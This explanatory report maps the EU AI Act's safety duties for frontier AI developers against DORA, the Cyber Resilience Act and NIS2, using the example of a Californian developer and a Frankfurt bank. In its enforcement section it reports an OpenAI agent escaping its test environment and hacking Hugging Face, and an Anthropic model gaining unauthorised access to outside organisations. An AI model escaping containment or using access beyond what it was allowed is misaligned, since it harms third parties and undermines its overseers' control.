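# What EU cybersecurity law covers of the safety duties on frontier AI developers: mapping DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act against the AI Act

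## Which EU laws are being compared, and whom does each one bind?

The European Union regulates the companies that train the most capable AI models mainly through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Three EU cybersecurity laws may also apply to these companies: the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for the financial sector, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) for hardware and software products, and the NIS2 directive for organisations in listed sectors. All four laws contain duties to assess risks, secure systems and report incidents. To avoid repeating this work, compliance teams at companies covered by several of the laws draw up regulatory mappings, which compare the duties in one law with those in another, row by row. A mapping for AI could in principle show which safety duties of AI developers existing cybersecurity law already covers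 and which it does not.

The laws bind different parties. Suppose a developer in California offers its newest model to a bank in Frankfurt, which wants to use it to answer customers' questions and help assess loan applications. The AI Act binds the developer because it trained the model and supplies it in the EU. DORA binds the bank, which has to manage the risks of the digital services it buys. If the developer also ships a desktop application for the bank's staff to install, the CRA may bind the developer too, as the manufacturer of a product. If the bank builds its own loan-assessment tool on the model, the bank also takes on AI Act duties. Each law requires a company to assess risks, but the risks differ between laws, and sometimes the company responsible does too.

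### The four laws

Of the four, only the AI Act is about AI. It binds the "provider". In the European Commission's online copy of the Act, *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, even free of charge. "AI developer" usually means the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act applies to providers outside the Union as well as those in it, according to the consolidated wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The class is the nearest thing in EU law to a "frontier model", meaning one of the most capable models of its time.

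DORA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, requires financial firms to be able to withstand, respond to and recover from disruptions to their technology, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. The European Union's full text lists twenty kinds of financial firm, from banks and insurers to crowdfunding platforms, followed by "ICT third-party service providers", the companies that sell them information and communication technology services. The duties on risk management, testing and incident reporting fall on "financial entities", a defined term that excludes these suppliers. DORA mostly affects suppliers through their contracts with financial firms. A supplier comes under direct EU oversight only if the European financial supervisory authorities designate it as critical, after which one of them becomes its "Lead Overseer".

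The CRA, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, regulates "products with digital elements", a legal term that covers both software and hardware. It mainly binds manufacturers, who must meet cybersecurity requirements in design, development and production and handle vulnerabilities afterwards, as the opening article in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act* sets out. The CRA applies only if the product's intended or foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network, according to Springlex's *Article 2 Scope*, a reposted copy of the law. The CRA excludes medical devices, motor vehicles and certified aviation equipment because they have their own rules.

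NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, binds organisations that count as "essential" or "important" entities in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) note that these entities must follow both NIS2 and the AI Act when they develop or deploy AI systems. They found that the two laws overlap most in incident reporting and the handling of supply-chain risks. Training AI models is not a listed activity under NIS2, so the directive applies to a developer only if the company also carries out an activity that is listed. The most likely one is running a cloud computing service, and a recital of DORA, reposted by Springlex, confirms that NIS2 covers cloud providers.

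NIS2 is also the only directive among the four. An EU regulation is, in its standard closing formula, "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so a company can read its duties straight from the Official Journal. A directive requires member states to achieve a result, and each state writes ("transposes") it into national law. A mapping row that cites NIS2 therefore cites something like a template, while the company's duty is set by a national statute, such as a German or Irish one, which may be stricter. This is largely not a problem for banks, because Article 1 of DORA makes DORA the sector-specific law for financial firms that would otherwise follow NIS2.

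| Law | Party it binds | Thing it regulates | Harm it aims at | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for models | The developer (the Act's "provider") | General-purpose AI model | Harm to health, safety, fundamental rights and society, including harm at scale | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| AI Act, rules for systems | The system's provider and its deployer | AI system, above all in high-risk uses | Harm to the health, safety and rights of the people affected | National authorities; the AI Office for most systems that a developer builds on its own model |
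| DORA | Financial firms; critical technology suppliers to a lesser extent | The firm's digital operations, including services it buys | Disruption of financial services | Financial supervisors; a Lead Overseer for critical suppliers |
| CRA | Manufacturers, and to a lesser extent importers and distributors | Hardware and software products | Attacks through insecure products | National market surveillance authorities |
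| NIS2 | Organisations in listed sectors | The organisation's networks and information systems | Disruption of important services by cyber incidents | National cybersecurity authorities |

Similar wording is most misleading in the harm column. DORA defines "ICT risk" as a circumstance in the use of network and information systems that may compromise their security, or that of the operations and services that depend on them. In the AI Act, "systemic risk" is a risk specific to the most capable models, with effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. A user could talk the model into helping design a pathogen without any server going down, any data leaking or the bank's service being interrupted. The AI Act's extra duties exist largely to prevent such events, but they would not count as incidents under DORA. Conversely, an outage that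 stops the bank's payments for an afternoon is serious under DORA but probably minor under the systemic-risk rules.

### Models and AI systems

The AI Act regulates models and AI systems separately, and a mapping that mixes them up will credit a developer with duties that belong to its customers. A model is the trained component, which consists mostly of its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who holds a copy run it. An AI system is a working application. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* calls models "essential components" of AI systems but adds that a model needs something more, for example a user interface, to become one. (Recitals are the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they do not create duties on their own.)

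The duties for the model continue to apply after someone has built it into a system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains how this affects an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. When an agent runs on another company's model, the model and the agent are regulated separately, and the two companies may have quite different duties. In the Frankfurt example, the developer is responsible for the model. The bank is responsible for the loan tool, both as its provider and as its "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The tool would count as high-risk because the Act lists assessing creditworthiness among its high-risk uses.

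Supervision divides along roughly the same line. The Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). That regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and changed the AI Office's responsibilities for AI systems. Under the new Article 75, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office also supervises AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. It would normally supervise a chat assistant that the Californian company sells as a finished application, while the national financial supervisor would oversee the bank's own loan tool.

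The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a bank that adapts a model to its own needs as a model developer only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. If the bank does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a third of 10^25 operations as the threshold for models with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. Fine-tuning a model on the bank's own correspondence takes far less computing power than this, so the model duties stay with the original developer.

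The AI Act and DORA use the word "provider" differently. In the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that puts a model or system on the market, while a "third-party service provider" in DORA is a company that sells digital services to a bank. The Californian developer is both. The AI Act imposes duties on it directly, but DORA in most cases affects it only through a demanding contract with the bank.

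### Four ways to supply a model

How a model reaches its users hardly matters under the AI Act, but it matters a great deal under the cybersecurity laws. Recital 97 of the AI Act mentions software libraries, programming interfaces, direct downloads and physical copies, and the Commission's guidelines add cloud services and copies on a customer's own infrastructure. Supplying a model in any of these ways places it on the market.

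Customers most often access a model over the internet. The developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and the customer sends requests through a web page or programming interface. For a bank, this appears to be an "ICT service" under DORA, which defines the term to include digital and data services that a company provides through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. The arrangement fits the CRA poorly because the customer receives no product, although the CRA does cover remote processing on which a product depends.

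The CRA applies to an installed application because a program on a laptop or phone that connects to a network is an ordinary software product, and the developer who sells it is a manufacturer. The model often still runs on the developer's servers, and whether the CRA also covers the model depends on the same exception for remote processing. DORA applies to the bank as before.

A customer that downloads a model's weights can run the model on its own machines. The developer may then provide no continuing service, which makes it hard to describe as a service provider under DORA. A bank that uses the model this way must still protect its "ICT assets" under DORA, meaning the software and hardware in the systems it uses, and a model on its own servers seems to be one. It is less clear whether a file of weights alone is a "product with digital elements" under the CRA.

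Last, a developer may use a model only inside the company, for instance to write code or run experiments before any release. The CRA does not apply because no product reaches the market, and DORA does not apply because there is no financial customer for it to bind. Whether the AI Act applies is less settled. Recital 97 exempts a developer's own model if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the recital excludes models with systemic risk from this exemption, saying they "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also withholds the exemption from these models.

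The articles are narrower. Article 3 excludes models from the definition while they are used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and it defines "putting into service" as supply for first use, or for own use, in the Union. A company that runs an unreleased model on American servers for its own research arguably falls outside the articles. The recital supports the opposite reading, but a recital cannot extend an article. It is therefore uncertain whether the Act covers purely internal use. This matters because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before anyone outside sees it.

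### What applies now

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2024 | Deadline for member states to transpose NIS2 |
| 17 January 2025 | DORA |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 11 September 2026 | CRA duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
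| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as credit scoring |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the CRA |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The DORA date comes from the consultation site *Regulation EU 2022/2554*, and the start date for CRA reporting comes from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The amended text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2025 as the starting date for the whole chapter on general-purpose models except Article 101, on fines for their developers, which began to apply on the Act's general date a year later. This is consistent with EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, which gives August 2026 for enforcement and August 2027 for older models.

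The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the two dates for high-risk systems, which had been 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The legislators said they did this because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply the rules. They did not postpone anything for general-purpose models. Some sources give the earlier dates, including Graux and colleagues, who wrote before the change, and a European Commission page of frequently asked questions.

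In December 2026, the Californian developer must comply with the AI Act's model duties, and the Commission can fine it for a breach if the model is new. The bank must comply with all of DORA. If a desktop application falls within the CRA's scope, its manufacturer must already report actively exploited vulnerabilities, but the CRA's design requirements will not bind it for another year. The AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply to the bank's loan tool until 2 December 2027. If the bank puts the tool into service before then, those rules will apply only once the bank significantly changes the tool's design.

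## What must the developers of the most capable AI models do under the AI Act?

The AI Act gives developers two sets of duties. Article 53 covers every company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, and deals mostly with documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds safety duties that only developers of models with systemic risk have to meet. It lists four duties and leaves most of its terms undefined. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025, provides the detail, and developers can follow it to show that they comply.

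### Duties for every general-purpose model

The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes roughly that much computation. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the test is only indicative. A model above the threshold may be too narrow to qualify, and a versatile one below it may still count.

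The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties. First, the developer must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, which the AI Office can request. This includes the model's architecture, its data and the energy used to train it.

Second, the developer must give information to companies that build AI systems on the model, without waiting for them to ask. In the Frankfurt example, the bank would learn what tasks the model is meant for, what uses the developer forbids, how to connect the model to other software and what kind of data went into its training. This information is meant to help the bank understand the model's limits and meet its own AI Act duties. DORA also makes banks ask their suppliers for information, but mainly so that they can keep their services running, so a supplier could provide everything needed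 under one law and still leave out most of what is needed under the other.

The remaining two duties are to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the training content. Neither is a safety duty, so the list at the end of this section omits them. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and other key information are exempt from the two documentation duties. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

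### How a model comes to have systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two routes into the class. The first is through "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The presumption based on 10^25 training operations belongs to this route. Under the second, the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria include capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to an older question-and-answer document from the Commission. A model trained with less computing power can therefore still be placed in the class.

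A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 52 AI Act*). The duty can therefore arise before training is finished, since a company planning a large training run usually knows how much computing power it will use.

The developer can use the same notification to argue that its model does not belong in the class, for example because it is much less capable than its training suggests. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, including while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the developer.

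10^25 may not be the right threshold. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a brief for the European think tank interface, reports that the Code's drafters expected the safety rules to cover 5 to 15 developers at any time, while about 33 models were already above the threshold in July 2025. The brief calls this a notable discrepancy, but it may be smaller than it looks, because the first figure counts companies and one company often has several models. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still has 10^25.

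### The four safety duties in Article 55

*Article 55*, from the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the law, sets out four duties for developers of the most capable models. First, they must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously. Second, they must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, whether these come from the model's development, release or use. Third, they must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Fourth, they must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

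Only the fourth is plainly a cybersecurity duty. The first, for instance, requires developers to test, among other things, how much a frontier model would help an attacker, whereas banks test whether an attacker could get into their systems. A developer whose servers are perfectly secure can still get bad results from testing its model.

The evaluation duty is also rare internationally. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that only the EU had a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Elsewhere, binding duties mostly fell on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms, much as DORA's duties fall on the bank. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading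 models, so the finding does not show that the EU is the only jurisdiction with such a duty.

Under Article 55, developers can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice, following a harmonised standard, or using "alternative adequate means" that the Commission then assesses. None of these options refers to DORA, the CRA or NIS2. A developer could submit a security audit made for one of those laws as evidence, but Article 55 does not oblige the Commission to accept it.

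### The legal weight of the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code over eleven months, with more than 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the safety and security chapter is about Article 55. Soder and Prović explain that technical standards would normally supply this kind of detail, but European standards bodies can take years to write them, and the duties were about to start.

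The Code is an accepted way for a developer to show that it complies. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A harmonised standard would carry more legal weight because it gives a developer that follows it a "presumption of conformity", meaning the developer counts as compliant with the duties the standard covers. No harmonised standard exists yet for general-purpose models.

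Developers who do not sign the Code of Practice have the same legal duties and must explain to the Commission why their own methods are good enough. Soder and Prović expected them to face closer scrutiny. A developer that signs and then ignores a commitment does not automatically break the law, but it loses its easiest proof of compliance. The Commission can fine it if it has also breached Article 55.

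By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list. A mapping based on the Code alone would describe what most of the leading Western developers have promised, but could be wrong about how Meta meets the same articles of the AI Act.

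### What a developer does under each commitment

The Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains ten commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

Under Commitment 1, the developer writes a safety and security framework. This standing document sets out how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks, when it will test a model during development, and what protections it will add as capabilities grow. Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already had similar policies. The Code goes further by requiring, for instance, that they define risk thresholds in advance.

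Commitment 2 is about identifying risks. The developer searches for systemic risks that its model might pose and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm. Whatever this search turns up, the developer must always assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm: the model makes it easier to cause an attack or accident with such materials.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
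- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside these four. Under the Code, a developer must consider such threats in its general search for risks, but it must fully analyse only those it identifies as systemic risks.

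Under Commitment 3, the developer analyses the risk. For biological weapons, for example, it gathers what outsiders already know about the danger, tests how much the model helps with relevant tasks, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. After release, it monitors how people use the model in case the estimate was wrong. It also has independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone suitable. It was not obvious who would count as suitable. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

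Under Commitment 4, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must set the criteria beforehand, usually as levels of capability, such as being able to give substantial help to a person with basic training in biology. The developer then compares its results with these levels, leaves a safety margin for error, and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add protections, or else hold back or withdraw the model. This may be the most demanding commitment, because it can stop a product that works as intended. But the developer chooses the criteria, so the commitment's effectiveness depends heavily on whether the AI Office challenges weak ones.

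Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, which reduce the harm a model can do. The developer might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what users ask for, or give access to a few trusted customers first. Under the Code, the developer chooses which mitigations to use, but they should still work when users try to get around them. Commitment 6 covers security mitigations, which prevent people from stealing the model or accessing it without authorisation. This commitment is the closest to ordinary cybersecurity, and a later section compares it with the other laws.

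Under Commitment 7, the developer sends the AI Office a model report by the time of release or, in some cases, shortly afterwards. The report describes the model, its evaluation results, and the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The developer must update it if those reasons no longer hold.

Under Commitment 8, the developer decides who oversees systemic risk, who manages it day to day and who checks their work, and gives these people enough money and staff. Soder and Prović note a weakness in the protection of whistleblowers. Earlier drafts had their own provisions on this, but the final text only refers to the existing EU directive, which would probably not protect employees in the United States.

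Under Commitment 9, the developer looks for serious incidents involving its model, investigates them and reports them to the AI Office, with deadlines that depend on the harm. Under Commitment 10, it keeps documentation on the model's design, evaluations and mitigations for the AI Office, and publishes summaries of its framework and model reports where needed to deal with systemic risks.

### Enforcement since August 2026

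During the first year, the AI Office assumed that signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment were acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties in full.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German AI news site, lists the Commission's powers. The Commission can demand documents and information, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Before giving such an order, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

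Fines go up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The percentage is the higher figure for any company with turnover above €500 million. A developer also risks a fine for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, even if the model is safe.

The AI Office began by asking developers for information, sending its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an article on the news site Euractiv, reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner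 for technology, told the site that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

Accounts differ on who received the requests. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, reports that most went to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Virkkunen said in October that the first requests went to the developers of the most advanced models around the world. Both accounts could be true if the Commission was describing different batches.

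The safety questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Under security, the AI Office also asked whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. This question concerns the harm a model could do to others, while cybersecurity rules mostly protect systems from intruders.

Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission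 has also acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on a separate incident in May. The Commission holds that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Some lawyers doubt that they cover models still in testing, a dispute which a later section discusses.

All the steps reported so far are requests for information, not fines or orders to restrict a model, though in September a Commission spokesman mentioned recalls as an option for extreme cases. It is hard to tell how far the AI Office could go with its present staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the legal powers are sufficient but that the Office needs more resources and political backing. The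 Office has also opened separate channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on a model, so the bank in Frankfurt could report the developer if it never received the information it needs.

### The duties to compare

The table lists the developer's safety duties. The first two apply to all general-purpose models except those covered by the open-source exception, and the others apply only to models with systemic risk. The duties on the safety framework, the release decision and internal responsibility come from the Code, and the Act does not mention them separately. A developer that has not signed the Code could comply with Article 55 in another way.

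| No. | Duty | What the developer must do | Article of the AI Act | Commitment in the Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical documentation | Keep records of the model's design, training and testing for the authorities | 53(1)(a) | 10, for models with systemic risk |
| 2 | Customer information | Tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do | 53(1)(b) | None; the Code's Transparency chapter covers it |
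| 3 | Notification and model report | Tell the Commission about a model with systemic risk, and report on its risks by the time of release | 52(1) for the notification; the report comes from the Code | 7 |
| 4 | Safety framework | Write down, follow and update a process for managing systemic risks | 55(1)(b), through the Code | 1 |
| 5 | Risk assessment | Identify and analyse systemic risks, always including the four required ones, and keep monitoring after release | 55(1)(b) | 2 and 3 |
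| 6 | Model evaluation | Test what the model can do and how it behaves, including under adversarial testing | 55(1)(a) | 3 |
| 7 | Release decision | Set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and go ahead only if the model meets them | 55(1)(b), through the Code | 4 |
| 8 | Safety mitigations | Reduce the harm that the model can do or help others to do | 55(1)(b) | 5 |
| 9 | Model security | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft and unauthorised access | 55(1)(d) | 6 |
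| 10 | Incident reporting | Track serious incidents and report them, with corrective measures, to the AI Office | 55(1)(c) | 9 |
| 11 | Internal responsibility | Decide who in the company answers for systemic risk, and give them the means to manage it | 55(1)(b), through the Code | 8 |

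## How is a regulatory mapping made, and what have existing mappings found?

A regulatory mapping can list each of the eleven duties in the table above in its own row, next to the nearest duty in DORA, the CRA or NIS2. Finding the nearest duty is fairly easy, since all these laws use the same vocabulary of risks, measures and incidents. It is harder to fill in the last column, which records how the two duties are related.

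Many mappings leave that column out. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, point out that such a mapping shows only that two passages are related. Readers still have to study both documents to learn whether the passages are equivalent, whether they overlap or whether one is a precondition for the other. The guide covers cybersecurity and privacy documents, but most of its advice also applies to comparing laws.

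### From the model to the finished row

The person making the mapping first describes what the laws might regulate. For a developer, this means the model, how customers access it, and its known limits. The Californian company would write down that its model runs on its own servers, that the bank sends requests through a programming interface, that it also offers a desktop application, and that a persistent user can sometimes get dangerous advice from the model. These facts affect later rows of the mapping. Without the desktop application, for example, most of the CRA rows would probably disappear.

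The description also needs a boundary. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company in Cyprus mapped its security-monitoring software against the CRA. The team included the software's central server, its AI component and the programs on customers' machines, but left out the customers' operating systems, their log sources and the infrastructure the software runs on. Engineers, product managers and lawyers signed off on this boundary because every later document depended on it. Letting the boundary shift midway set the team back more than any other mistake.

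Scarfone and colleagues advise writing down five more things in advance: who will use the mapping, why they need it, what types of item it compares, in which direction it runs and how exhaustive it is. Direction matters because a mapping made in only one direction can miss gaps. *An Alignment Between the CRA’s Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK®’s Mitigations* (2025) compares the CRA with a widely used catalogue of attack techniques and defences. Mapping from the CRA to the catalogue shows that the catalogue has no good counterpart for data minimisation, data erasure or the coordination of vulnerability reports. The reverse mapping shows that the CRA has no good counterpart for threat intelligence, training, separate emergency communication channels or the handling of residual risks. For AI developers, the mapping should start from the AI Act, since the aim is to find AI Act duties that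 other laws do not cover.

Before comparing any wording, the mapper checks whether the other law applies. The law has to be in force, bind the company in question and regulate the thing the duty concerns. If any of these conditions fails, the law does not directly cover the duty. This check is usually quick, but it is easy to skip because two duties can match word for word and still bind different companies.

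The mapper then splits each duty into six parts: who must act, on what, when, against which harm, how, and under which supervisor. For example, Article 55 of the AI Act and DORA both contain a duty to assess and reduce risks. The "how" is similar, because under both, the company identifies and analyses its risks, takes measures and reviews the result. The other five parts differ. Under Article 55, a developer assesses a model for harm to society from its development onwards, and answers to the AI Office. Under DORA, a bank assesses its own technology for as long as it operates, mainly for disruption to its services, and answers to a financial supervisor. A comparison that treats each duty as a single block of text will mostly pick up the "how", because most of the words describe it.

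How finely to divide the duties is a matter of judgement. Scarfone and colleagues warn that mapping at the lowest possible level can take impractically long and give readers detail they do not want. Koutidis and colleagues' rule was to register the smallest item of software that could fail an obligation on its own. The same rule works for duties. A developer can assess its risks well and then release the model despite bad results, so risk assessment and the release decision need separate rows.

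Last, the mapper records the relation and the evidence for it, including both article numbers, the version of each law and a short reason. Published work sometimes relies on an outdated version. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) links the CRA to a large catalogue of security safeguards. It is dated 27 March 2026 but maps the Commission's 2022 proposal, not the law the EU adopted in 2024. Graux and colleagues, in their study for the European Parliament, cite Articles 10 and 11 of the CRA for vulnerability handling and incident reporting, as numbered in the proposal, but the adopted law has these duties in Articles 13 and 14. Scarfone and colleagues recommend having other experts review a sample of rows early on, which may catch such errors as well as individual bias.

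### Types of relation

Scarfone and colleagues offer four ready-made styles of mapping. A concept crosswalk shows only that two items are related, and a structural mapping records which items are parts of others in a document's hierarchy. The other two styles describe how items are related, which makes them more useful for mapping laws.

In a set-theory mapping, an item can be equal to another, a subset of it, a superset of it, partly overlap with it ("intersects with"), or have no relationship to it. The mapper also has to state whether the comparison is based on the items' wording, their meaning or the result of carrying them out, because the basis can change the answer. For example, two of NIST's own requirements on managing identities are almost identical, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". They only intersect when compared by wording but are equal in meaning,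 provided that both documents use these words for the same people. For laws, the result is usually the best basis, since a company wants to know what it will have to do.

A supportive mapping records how one item helps to achieve another. The first item may be an integral part of the second, an example of how to achieve it, or something that must come before it. Mappers can also mark two items as contrary. This style works well for mapping evidence. Suppose a developer commissions a penetration test, which is a simulated attack, on its desktop application to help comply with the CRA. The test could support the developer's security duty under Article 55 as an example of how to meet part of it. The developer could meet that part without the test, and the test alone would not be enough.

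None of NIST's relations records who has to act. This is rarely a problem for security frameworks, because one organisation normally wants to follow both documents. The same is true of the 2024 mapping of CRA requirements to technical standards by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A standard does not bind anyone by itself, and a manufacturer chooses the standards that help it meet the CRA, so the main question is how much of each requirement a standard addresses. When both documents are laws, two duties can be equal in wording, meaning and result, but the developer may still gain nothing from the match because the second duty binds somebody else.

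Scarfone and colleagues allow for custom relations where the existing ones do not fit. Four are enough for comparing the AI Act with cybersecurity law:

| Relation | When it holds | Example | Nearest NIST relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cover | The law itself treats meeting one duty as meeting another | A high-risk AI system that is also a product can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement through the CRA | None, because it depends on a legal rule and not on similarity |
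| Partial cover | The other law binds the same party but asks for less or addresses a narrower harm | DORA requires a bank to protect its systems, including an AI tool for assessing loans | "Subset of" or "intersects with" |
| Indirect cover | The other law binds the developer's customer, and reaches the developer only through a contract | A bank passes security demands from DORA on to the developer | "Supports", at most |
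| Gap | The duty has no counterpart | DORA, the CRA and NIS2 do not require a developer to test whether its model helps people make biological weapons | "No relationship" |

*CYBERFORT* (Kekatos, Koutidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a compliance tool in which users grade each requirement as fully covered, partially covered, not covered, not applicable or requiring review. The last label is useful while a mapping is unfinished. Some rows for AI developers may need it for a long time because the law is unsettled, for instance on whether a file of model weights is a product under the CRA.

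### A worked row: the security of a credit-scoring tool

For cybersecurity, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses and change their use, outputs or performance. The Frankfurt bank's loan tool will have to meet this requirement, and the bank must already follow DORA's rules on technology risk.

| Part of the duty | AI Act, Article 15 | DORA's technology-risk rules | Comparison |
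|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The bank, as provider of the tool | The bank, as a financial entity | Same |
| On what | The loan tool | All the bank's network and information systems, including the tool | DORA is wider |
| When | Throughout the tool's life, from December 2027 | Continuously, since January 2025 | DORA applies earlier |
| Against which harm | Outsiders changing how the tool works, which could harm loan applicants | Compromised systems and data, and disrupted services | Partly the same |
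| How | Security measures suited to the risk, including measures against attacks specific to AI where appropriate | A documented framework for protecting systems, detecting attacks, recovering and testing | Mostly the same, but only the AI Act names attacks specific to AI |
| Supervisor | The national financial supervisor | A financial supervisor, which is the European Central Bank for the largest banks | Same for most banks |

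DORA partially covers the AI Act duty, including much of its substance. The access controls, monitoring, backups and tests that the bank runs for DORA also protect the loan tool, and the bank can reuse its records of them as evidence under the AI Act.

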